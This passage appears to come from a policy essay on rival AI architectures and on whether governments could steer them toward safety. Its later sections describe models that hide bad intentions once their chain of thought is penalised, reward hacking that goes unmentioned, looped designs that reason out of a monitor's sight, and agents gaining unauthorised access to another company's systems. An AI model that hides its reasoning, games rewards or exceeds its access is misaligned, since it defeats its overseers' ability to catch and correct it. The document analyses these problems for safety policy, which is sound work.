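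Some hybrids are very large. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, built by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. According to Kimi (2026), only two proprietary models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were better overall at the time.

The recurrent layers have improved since the first attempts. In the simplest kind of linear attention, the layer stores each piece of information v under a label k by adding it to a memory S:

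S_new = S_old + v·kᵀ.

If the memory holds 3 under some label and the new value is 5, the layer will read back 8, a mixture of the two. Gated DeltaNet, the design used in Olmo Hybrid, first erases what the memory holds under that label. Leaving out its adjustable settings, and with k of length 1, the rule is

S_new = S_old(I − k·kᵀ) + v·kᵀ.

The layer now reads back 5. (I is the identity matrix, which leaves the memory unchanged.) But the memory still has a fixed size, so it loses details as a text gets longer. Raschka explains in *Hybrid Attention* that keeping some attention layers lets the model look up exact earlier words. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that three teams independently settled on three recurrent layers for each attention layer. This looks like the start of a new dominant design.

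The Chinese company MiniMax went the other way, returning to full attention for its M2 model after releasing a hybrid. Sun recounts in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that small hybrids had looked just as good on the usual benchmarks, but at a larger scale they were clearly worse at reasoning that combines several separate facts. This may be because MiniMax's hybrid used an older kind of linear attention, with seven such layers for every full-attention layer. Kimi K3 suggests that the weakness is not inherent in hybrids. MiniMax has since moved away from full attention again. According to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*, its M3 model uses sparse attention, which compares each token with only a selection of earlier ones.

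Nobody outside the leading American companies knows how much the architectures of their closed models have changed. Interconnects guesses there is about an even chance that at least one of the three main models uses recurrent layers.

Models with no attention have done worse. Falcon Mamba had about as many parameters and training tokens as Olmo Hybrid, but on a test of finding information in texts of 64,000 tokens, it scored 0 and the hybrid scored 85. The two models had different training data, so the architecture may not account for the whole gap. But in Merrill and colleagues' controlled experiments on small models, with up to a billion parameters, those made only of Gated DeltaNet layers slightly outperformed transformers. Without a large trial, it's hard to say whether larger models would keep that advantage.

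### Diffusion models and world models

Conventional language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time, each depending on those before it. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills in several at each step, so it can write faster. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warned that chips tuned for transformers might cause the industry to neglect this approach.

Training is the main obstacle. A widely cited study found that a diffusion model needs about 16 times as much computation as an autoregressive one to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to check this figure. They started with a similar method and changed one thing at a time:

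| Method | Training computation (autoregressive = 1) |
|---|---|
| Original approach | 17.8 |
| Score tokens in the order in which the model fills them | 12.8 |
| Also write the text in blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Also process finished and unfinished text in separate parts of the network | 7.8 |
| Same, with blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 |

The models were the same, so the fall from 17.8 to 12.8 came entirely from changing the test. The older test scored them on filling in tokens in random order, which they never do in use. A funder relying on it would have thought diffusion models were considerably worse than they were. The improvement from smaller blocks is less encouraging for anyone who wants a real alternative to autoregressive models, because the model writes the blocks in order and would itself be autoregressive if each block were one token.

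Existing chips also suit diffusion in one respect. Nvidia's H100 can do about 300 calculations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. An autoregressive model serving eight users produces only eight tokens each time it reads its weights, which leaves most of that capacity idle. A diffusion model that generates text in blocks of 32 tokens can work on 256 tokens at once for the same eight users. Wang and colleagues cite openly available diffusion models that generate text about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive models of similar accuracy.

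Faster generation could eventually offset the higher cost of training a diffusion model. If training an autoregressive model costs T and running it costs S, a diffusion model would cost about 7.8T + 0.4S, and would be cheaper overall once S exceeds about 11 times T. This assumes the training figures, which come from models of at most about 2 billion parameters, also apply to much larger ones.

Google has found a cheaper way to start by building DiffusionGemma, which has 26 billion parameters, on its existing Gemma 4 models. It generates text up to four times as fast, but Flennerhag's *DiffusionGemma* still recommends the autoregressive versions where quality matters most. The start-up Inception released Mercury 2, a diffusion model for reasoning, in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*. Diffusion models have therefore become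 products, but none leads the field.

World models are harder to compare because they have a different task. They predict how an environment will change, often in response to an action, which could help a robot plan its movements. Yann LeCun, whose research CIFAR supported, left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that develops them. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* also discusses code world models, which learn what happens inside a computer as a program runs. Meta's code world model is an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which learns from video and can guide a robot arm, is also built from transformers. World models may therefore be a new use of the dominant design rather than a threat to it.

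| Alternative | What changes | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Most attention layers | Close to the best models |
| Purely recurrent model | All attention layers | Small models only |
| Diffusion model | The order of writing | Useful where speed matters |
| World model | What the model predicts | Mostly research and robotics |

All four are neural networks that learn from large amounts of data, so in Dosi's sense they belong to the same paradigm, deep learning. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses "paradigm" more narrowly, for the autoregressive transformer, but it also treats recurrent layers as a change within the existing framework. The contest between variants of the transformer is clearly undecided, but competition between deep learning and another paradigm has hardly begun, and the spread of hybrids is little evidence that anyone could start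 it.

### How large a push would have to be

The state was a much larger customer for reactors and solar panels than it is for AI. Among the US Navy and its main suppliers' civilian customers, the Navy accounted for about 85% of reactor projects started by the end of 1960, counting one reactor per ship. Gerarden's estimate implies that subsidies caused 78% of solar installations from 2010 to 2015.

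Companies supply most of the money in AI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Part of this spending pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (IEEE ComSoc, 2025) put the AI share at roughly 75% for a similar group of companies. At that share, AI would account for about $550 billion of the 2026 total.

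Programmes to develop alternative designs have far less money. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency gave £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which set out to combine world models with mathematical proofs, and £42 million to a programme on new kinds of AI hardware. LawZero, a Canadian non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI that doesn't pursue goals of its own, started in 2025 with about $30 million from donors. Together these budgets come to roughly $165 million over several years, while the four companies invest more than 3,000 times as much in AI in a single year.

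| Case | State or charitable money | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors, to 1960 | About 85% | Naval ships and power reactors combined |
| Solar power, 2010–15 | 78% | Panels installed |
| US defence contracts with four AI developers, 2025 | About 0.15% | AI investment by the four large companies in 2026 |
| Three programmes for alternative AI designs | About 0.03% | The same investment |

The defence contracts were worth up to $200 million each. The percentages measure different things, but the gap between them is too wide for this to matter much.

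The ratio of 3,000 to one exaggerates the problem, because companies use most of their data centres to run existing products. If, for illustration, they used 1% of this investment for experiments on architecture, that would still be $5.5 billion, or 33 times the three budgets combined. Those experiments would also include many of the alternatives a funder might want to support.

Testing a design costs far less than making it dominant. Wang and colleagues used about 136,000 hours of GPU time, which would cost roughly half a million dollars at $4 an hour. A charity can easily pay for that. But Sun found that weaknesses may appear only in large models, and that harder tasks need much more computation to give clear results. Suppose an autoregressive model costs $100 million to train. At Wang and colleagues' ratio of 7.8, an equally good diffusion model would cost $780 million. For one attempt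 at one model, a funder would have to cover the extra $680 million, which is four times the three programmes' combined budgets.

A large government could afford several such attempts. Hooker cites a $1.5 billion American programme for microelectronics and a $47 billion Chinese semiconductor fund, both from 2018, but doubts that even these sums are enough, because hardware based on new materials takes 10–20 years to develop and industry spends far more. Most public money for chips also goes to producing the kinds that companies already want, which strengthens the current design.

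### China's interest in other routes

China's government has shown more interest than most in alternatives to large language models. In August 2025 its State Council called for research on several technical routes and on new basic architectures for AI models. The state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, is trying to build agents that learn from little data and act on built-in values. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–30 five-year plan list embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines, among the industries of the future.

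These policies don't commit to one design. The State Council's text is technology-neutral, and embodied AI is a category of products, many of which use transformers. The government hasn't published a budget for alternative architectures that could be compared with companies' spending on language models.

Chinese laboratories do produce many of the alternatives. Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed institute, develops the Intern models. *Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026) argues that transformers can't keep growing on present hardware, because they mix knowledge with reasoning and so need nearly all their parameters in fast memory. The proposed design would keep only the reasoning part there and fetch knowledge from cheaper storage when needed. Kimi K3 partly supports this argument, since its weights fill about 1.4 terabytes and the company recommends running it on at least 64 chips. But it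 is also the largest open model so far, which suggests that transformers can still grow.

At least 12 of the 15 linear-attention hybrids on Raschka's list are also Chinese. American export controls limit China's access to the best chips, which gives its companies a strong reason to prefer designs that need less computation. If the controls did push them towards hybrids, then hybrids would be another technology selected as a side effect, like the light-water reactor. But Nvidia also builds hybrids, and it has no shortage of chips.

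### What makes AI different from reactors and solar panels

A small research group can influence the whole industry without paying for factories, because anyone can copy software immediately. Researchers published Gated DeltaNet in December 2024, and nine months later the Chinese company Alibaba used it in a large model. Moonshot AI also contributed code for running its new layers efficiently to vLLM, a free program that many of its competitors use. But companies can also abandon a design quickly, as MiniMax did, so a subsidised architecture may lose its users when the subsidy ends.

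Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, whereas a nuclear reactor can run for sixty. The industry is also growing so fast that most of its equipment is new. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capital spending at over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about a quarter of the more than $2 trillion they have spent in their entire history. A rival architecture therefore gets a new chance with each generation of chips, but its supporters have to persuade chip designers two or three years in advance, when it probably has few users.

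AI systems now do part of the research themselves. An early version of Kimi K3 did most of the kernel optimisation late in K3's own development. In a separate test, K3 wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a chip) that performed about as well as standard tools. MiniMax estimates that its models do 30–50% of the daily work on one stage of training, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. If this kind of help becomes cheap, missing software, which held back Olmo Hybrid, will be a much smaller obstacle for new designs.

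The same automation also helps the leaders, which have the best models and the most chips to run them on. Faster development and adoption would bring lock-in sooner and leave a government fewer years to act, and public programmes often take a year or more just to choose their projects.

The industry's concentration may give governments their best opportunity to steer AI architectures. A handful of companies buy most of the advanced chips and Nvidia sells most of them, so a government could influence architectures through rules without matching anyone's spending. *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, which draws on the history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States, predicts that state control over AI will grow through instruments such as export controls. But export controls restrict who gets chips, and the same chips can run transformers, hybrids and diffusion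 models.

A rule about architectures would need inspectors with access to the models, since outsiders can't tell whether the leading closed models use recurrent layers. It would also bind only the companies within one country's reach, like Canada's choice of reactor. An American or European rule would leave Chinese developers free to keep improving the design it discouraged.

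## Whether steering would produce safer AI

A government could change the dominant AI design without knowing whether it had reduced the danger. Most earlier steering efforts had goals that anyone could check, such as cheaper electricity or bulbs that use less power, but there is no agreed way to measure how likely an AI system is to deceive its operators or escape their control.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

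The general argument for steering on safety grounds is called differential technology development, close to a phrase the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in 2002. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues set it out as a policy principle in *Differential technology development* (2022). They want governments and funders to consider how technologies affect one another's risks, then delay those that add to a risk and advance those that reduce it. Three kinds of technology can help. A safety technology makes the risky one less dangerous, a defensive technology protects people from its effects, and a substitute does the same job with less risk. For coal power, examples are carbon capture, sea walls and wind turbines.

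Timing matters even if every technology eventually arrives. Suppose a dangerous technology appears five years before its safeguard and carries a 2% risk of disaster in each unprotected year. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If funders bring the safeguard forward by three years, the risk falls to about 4%. Steering may therefore only need to speed up a safeguard by a few years, which is a more modest aim than making a design permanently dominant.

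The published version of the paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), gives two practical requirements. Somebody must be able to anticipate or identify what the technologies will do, and somebody must be able to change their relative timing. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Whether they are possible for AI architectures depends on the proposal.

### Three proposals

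Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, wants a substitute for AI agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger comes from combining great intelligence with agency, the ability to act on the world in pursuit of goals. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself and gain resources, since both help it reach the goal. The paper's proposed "Scientist AI" would have no such goals. One part would generate theories to explain its data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The paper claims that a system trained only to explain and predict has no motive to deceive or resist people.

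*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a family of approaches with three components: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification in that model. For a system that runs a power grid, the result might be a proof that it will cause a blackout less than once in 10,000 years, provided the model describes the grid correctly. This approach is meant to make AI safer because a proof covers every situation in the model, including those that testers would never think to try. Developers would have to supply the guarantee themselves above certain levels of risk or capability.

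A more modest proposal is to keep today's language models and try to preserve their readable reasoning. Before answering a hard question, a modern model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and a second AI system can check this text for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) asked developers to consider how their decisions, including the choice of architecture, affect this monitoring. It argues that when a model has to write down long chains of reasoning, people have a chance to catch a harmful plan before the model carries it out. The signatories included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

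The claim rests on the fact that information in a transformer moves only upwards through a fixed stack of layers. It can return to the bottom only through the text the model writes. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer performs one step of reasoning, and a task needs 1,000 steps that depend on one another. The model must go through the stack ten times and write something down at least nine times along the way.

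An architecture with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs the same layers several times before writing each token. With two loops, the same task needs only four written notes. With ten loops, the model could do all 1,000 steps without writing anything. (This differs from the recurrent layers in hybrid models, which carry a summary from one token to the next.)

### Knowing early which design is safer

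Steering for safety requires identifying the safer design while changing course is still practical. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described why this is difficult, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. Once the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The light-water reactor is the closest precedent, since utilities committed to it before full-scale plants had run.

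The Collingridge dilemma looks worse for AI in one respect. The systems that most worry Bengio and colleagues are more capable than any that exist, so a small prototype may not show the dangerous behaviour. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

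Rare failures are hard to measure, even when testers are honest. If a design fails disastrously in one task out of 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100,000. Comparing two designs would take at least two such trials, and the tasks would have to resemble real use.

However, some safety properties follow from a design's structure, and engineers can work them out before anyone builds the system. For example, a transformer's structure limits its hidden reasoning, and researchers could predict that looping would weaken this limit without first seeing an accident. AI experiments are also much cheaper than experimental reactors, and a company can replace its software within months. The stage of Collingridge's dilemma when changing course becomes expensive may therefore come later for AI than it did for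 nuclear power.

The prediction was still incomplete. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that both some architectural changes and better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, help models reason without writing anything down. Later training can also give models more control over what they write in their chains of thought. A government that had watched only architectures since 2025 would have missed how pretraining and later training affect whether chains of thought can be monitored.

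The structural argument for Scientist AI is harder to check. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training has one best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. But a real system will only approximate that solution, and part of their plan aims to prevent agency from emerging anyway. It therefore seems possible to establish a narrow property early, such as how many steps a model can hide, but much harder to establish early that a whole system is safe.

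### Writing the property into a rule

A regulator can't simply require AI to be safe. The rule has to name something that an inspector can check, and each proposal offers an obvious way to comply in form only:

| Aim | Possible rule | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| No agency | Sell only systems that answer questions | Let customers add a loop that acts on the answers |
| Proven safety | Supply a proof with each system | Choose a weak specification or an unrealistic model of the world |
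| Readable reasoning | Pass a readability test | Train the model to write innocent-looking reasoning |

Exploiting the first loophole takes very little skill. A customer can ask a question-answering system which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues want the system to refuse to give answers that would cause harm, but a rule about what companies sell would not ensure that it does.

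The third loophole can arise even when developers are honest. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when models were penalised for expressing bad intentions in their chains of thought, most of the misbehaviour continued but the models hid their intentions.

Google measured a similar effect in a small experimental training run, according to the safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The experiment concerned reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task to earn the reward without doing the work. When the training process had access to the model's reasoning, the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common.

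Suppose hacking also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned about 89. At the end there would be 126 hacks, of which it would have mentioned about 80. An inspector who counted only the hacks the model mentioned would have reported that hacking fell by about 10% when it had risen.

The closest precedent is the US government's rule that agencies buy OSI products, because agencies could comply on paper and keep running TCP/IP. The comparison fits companies that comply reluctantly. But training adds another difficulty, because it can reward a model for exploiting a loophole that nobody at the company noticed. China's energy-density rule was easier to enforce because a battery can't learn to behave differently during an inspection.

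Regulators could avoid part of this problem by controlling how developers build a model instead of how its reasoning looks. They could limit the number of loops, or forbid rewarding or punishing the chain of thought. An inspector with access to the code and training records could check both. Even a developer that accepts such a rule may break it by accident, as OpenAI did when it graded some models' chains of thought. OpenAI presented evidence that this had done little harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found most of that evidence reassuring, but some doubt remained.

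Researchers are also developing better tests. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A polished explanation that leaves out the decisive step should score well on legibility and badly on coverage. But both are proxies, and a company could make the scores less informative by training its models to raise them.

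### Replacing agents or joining them

If companies use a safer design alongside the dangerous one, the danger may remain. The phase-out of incandescent bulbs is the relevant precedent because the law removed the old product as well as helping a new one. However, Scientist AI is a poorer replacement for agents than LEDs are for incandescent bulbs. An LED fits the same socket and does the same job, but a system that only explains and predicts can't write and test a program overnight without supervision, so customers who want work done would still want agents. In the terms of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, Scientist AI and agents are weak substitutes, and the use of agents could keep growing while Scientist AI improves.

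Bengio and colleagues would prefer that society not build highly capable general agents until it knows how to control them, but they propose Scientist AI as a guardrail in case society builds them sooner. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. With a limit of 0.1%, for instance, it would block an action with an estimated 0.5% chance of harm. In this role, Scientist AI would be a safety technology in Sandbrink and colleagues' sense, and it could do some good without replacing general agents.

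How much steering reduced harm would depend on how companies responded. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A guardrail that blocks 90% of these leaves 10. If the guardrail makes companies confident enough to let agents take ten times as many actions, the number of harmful ones returns to 100. Society would get ten times as much useful work with the same amount of harm, which may be acceptable for small mistakes but not for catastrophes.

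Scientist AI could also speed up the development of agents. One of its intended uses is research on how to build more intelligent systems safely. A good model of the world is equally helpful for predicting whether an action will cause harm and for finding actions that achieve a goal. If the research became public, companies could use it for agents without adopting the guardrail.

This premise holds better for readable reasoning, because transformers with few loops and those with many compete for the same job. Even so, market share may be the wrong measure. A country that keeps a tenth of its old bulbs still gets most of the energy savings, but if the greatest danger comes from the most capable AI system, that system's design matters more than the designs of a hundred weaker ones. That system may not be on the market at all, if its developer uses it only internally.

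### Keeping companies and rival states to the design

A safer architecture that performs worse gives every developer a reason to abandon it. Consider a company that would gain G from secretly using the forbidden design, and an inspector who would catch it with probability q. The penalty P deters the company only if

q × P > G.

If breaking the rule gains a company $10 billion and the chance of detection is 25%, the penalty has to exceed $40 billion to deter it. If inspectors raised the chance of detection to 80%, this threshold would fall to $12.5 billion. A smaller performance gap reduces the necessary penalty in the same proportion, so research that makes the safe design cheaper also makes the rule easier to enforce.

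No government can impose such a penalty on a rival state. Canada kept its own reactor design for half a century while most of the world chose light water, but its experience is only a limited precedent for AI. Canadian customers could not easily buy electricity from a French or Japanese reactor, whereas a company can switch to a foreign AI model in an afternoon. Canada's choice also served its purpose without other countries changing theirs. If an uncontrolled AI system can cause harm across borders, a country that adopts the safe design alone bears the full burden of doing so but gets only part of the protection.

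In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI research. In September, several heads of AI companies called for slower development, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles.

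The objection depends on the safe design performing much worse. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that systems with safety guarantees could stay competitive with other systems, though nobody has yet shown this for a general-purpose system. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a different argument in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by confidence in monitoring. If companies can't safely use a model that they can't monitor, readable reasoning has commercial value, and a design that gives it up is less attractive than its test scores suggest.

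A company's self-interest would help most against failures that hurt the company itself, such as an agent that deletes a customer's data. It would help less if a hidden-reasoning model benefited its developer while most of the risk fell on other people. Pachocki wants widely mandated safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce, so he doesn't rely on self-interest.

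Some arrangements for cooperation have begun to appear. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a common standards body. In October the White House and some leading companies released a joint commitment on advanced AI. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the commitment a positive step towards self-regulation but notes that it is voluntary.

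Plan A, a proposal from the non-profit AI Futures Project, goes much further. The United States and China would let each other see all AI research, including architecture designs, and could agree to ban whatever looked too dangerous (Cotra, 2026, *Total research transparency would be nice*). That would solve the problem of detection, but both governments would have to give up secrets that each now regards as an advantage.

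### The case against arguing from history

A sceptic could object that none of the precedents involved a technology that might work against its owners. Governments steered reactors, solar panels and light bulbs for reasons of cost, energy or national pride, and most of the losing designs were more expensive or less convenient. Evidence about solar subsidies cannot establish whether a non-agentic AI system would stay non-agentic.

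Vermeer accepts that none of his four technologies is a perfect analogue for AI, and argues that the right comparison depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI needs large, visible physical assets, controls like those on nuclear technology may be suitable. If it is cheap and widely accessible, he thinks genetic engineering is a better model. He also finds that physical assets are much easier to govern than knowledge or software. Rules about architecture may therefore be hard to enforce, since an architecture is a set of ideas that can be described in a research paper.

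The history of nuclear weapons shows that rival states sometimes hold back. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, although dozens could have. Governments limited the spread by controlling materials and agreeing on norms, without having to persuade anyone to adopt a safer bomb design. This precedent for restraint is therefore little evidence about whether one AI architecture could be replaced with another.

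The sceptics are right that history can't settle the four premises. History is most useful for finding weak points in a plan, such as a rule that people claim to follow but don't. Experiments on AI systems that address the same point deserve more weight. For example, Google's figures on hidden reward hacking are better evidence about readability rules than anything in the history of computer networks.

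### Changing the paradigm or choosing a variant

In *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Xiaochang Li makes a broad case for leaving the present paradigm. Machine learning from large amounts of data predicts the results of a process without describing how the process works, and Li argues that this makes bias and misinformation part of the method. Li also argues that the method's rise was not inevitable. IBM's statistical speech recognition depended on computing power that other groups lacked and on about 100 million words of training text, which came from 100,000 pages of testimony that the company had digitised for an antitrust case.

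If Li is right, adjusting an architecture can't remove these harms, but that doesn't show that another paradigm would be safer. Experts can write their own prejudices into a rule-based system. Nobody has built a rule-based system with the general abilities of a modern language model, so the two can't be compared at the same level of capability. A funder would have to support the alternative for years before learning whether it was both useful and safer.

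Bengio and colleagues intend to build Scientist AI with deep learning, using neural networks to approximate the probabilities they want. They would mainly change the purpose of the training, so the change is less radical than it may appear. Keeping deep learning avoids the cost of new chips and lets existing researchers take part, but it also makes the system harder to regulate by architecture, because a developer can train the same network to predict or to pursue goals.

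Choosing among variants of the transformer takes much less foresight, because the property is specific, engineers can test for it, and the safer variant is already in use. But the benefit is smaller. Korbak and colleagues call monitoring imperfect, and a chain of thought can look harmless while the model does its harmful reasoning internally. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning.

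Readable reasoning has nevertheless proved useful outside the laboratory. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how OpenAI's internal agents gained unauthorised access in 2026 to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

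### What developers have done since the 2025 appeal

Korbak and colleagues asked for better tests of monitorability, publication of the results, and the use of those results in decisions about training and release. They suggested that a developer that chose an architecture without a readable chain of thought should explain the decision in its system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks.

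Developers have made the most progress on testing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests in December 2025. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) then released most of the datasets and the code for the main score, g-mean², which multiplies the share of bad behaviour that a monitor catches by the share of good behaviour that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also discuss monitorability in their system cards, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk about the appeal.

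Decisions about design are harder to judge. In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth. The appeal, which Pachocki had signed, had named this line of research as a threat to monitoring. Pachocki replied that Astra's computations were at most about twice as deep as those of GPT-4, a model from 2023, and that he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the European Union's code of practice, the reporting requested in the appeal takes the form of a filing to the EU's AI Office.

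OpenAI reported that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The company attributes this mainly to the model's greater ability and says that the architecture contributed very little. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, doubts that greater ability explains the whole decline in monitorability, which was larger than earlier models would suggest. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI hasn't published enough about the architecture.

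OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it hasn't said what the limit is. Tomek Korbak, who led the appeal and later worked at OpenAI, wanted the leading companies to jointly commit never to train a large model that reasons mainly in hidden loops. They could make that commitment far more easily now than after one of them had built a successful product with such a model. According to the commentary, companies that start with a small amount of looping may not stop there if more loops improve performance.

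Limiting loops would not preserve monitoring indefinitely, however. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles evidence that models reason better without written text as their perplexity, or uncertainty about the next token, falls. A perplexity of 8 is like choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Every developer tries to reduce perplexity. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in the models the institute tested before release.

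Training may recover some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. This stage doesn't use a monitor, which reduces the danger of teaching the model to fool one. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose chains of thought had become less monitorable for different reasons. If the method also works on the largest models, a developer could improve readability without changing the architecture.

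Researchers disagree about how much effort readable reasoning deserves. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI considers it too fragile to be a foundation for long-term safety. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls it the best tool available and thinks losing it would be a tragedy. Both can be right, because a temporary safeguard is valuable if it lasts until researchers have a replacement. A limit on hidden loops makes sense as a way to gain that time, but it will offer very little protection if models can soon do dangerous work within an ordinary stack of layers.
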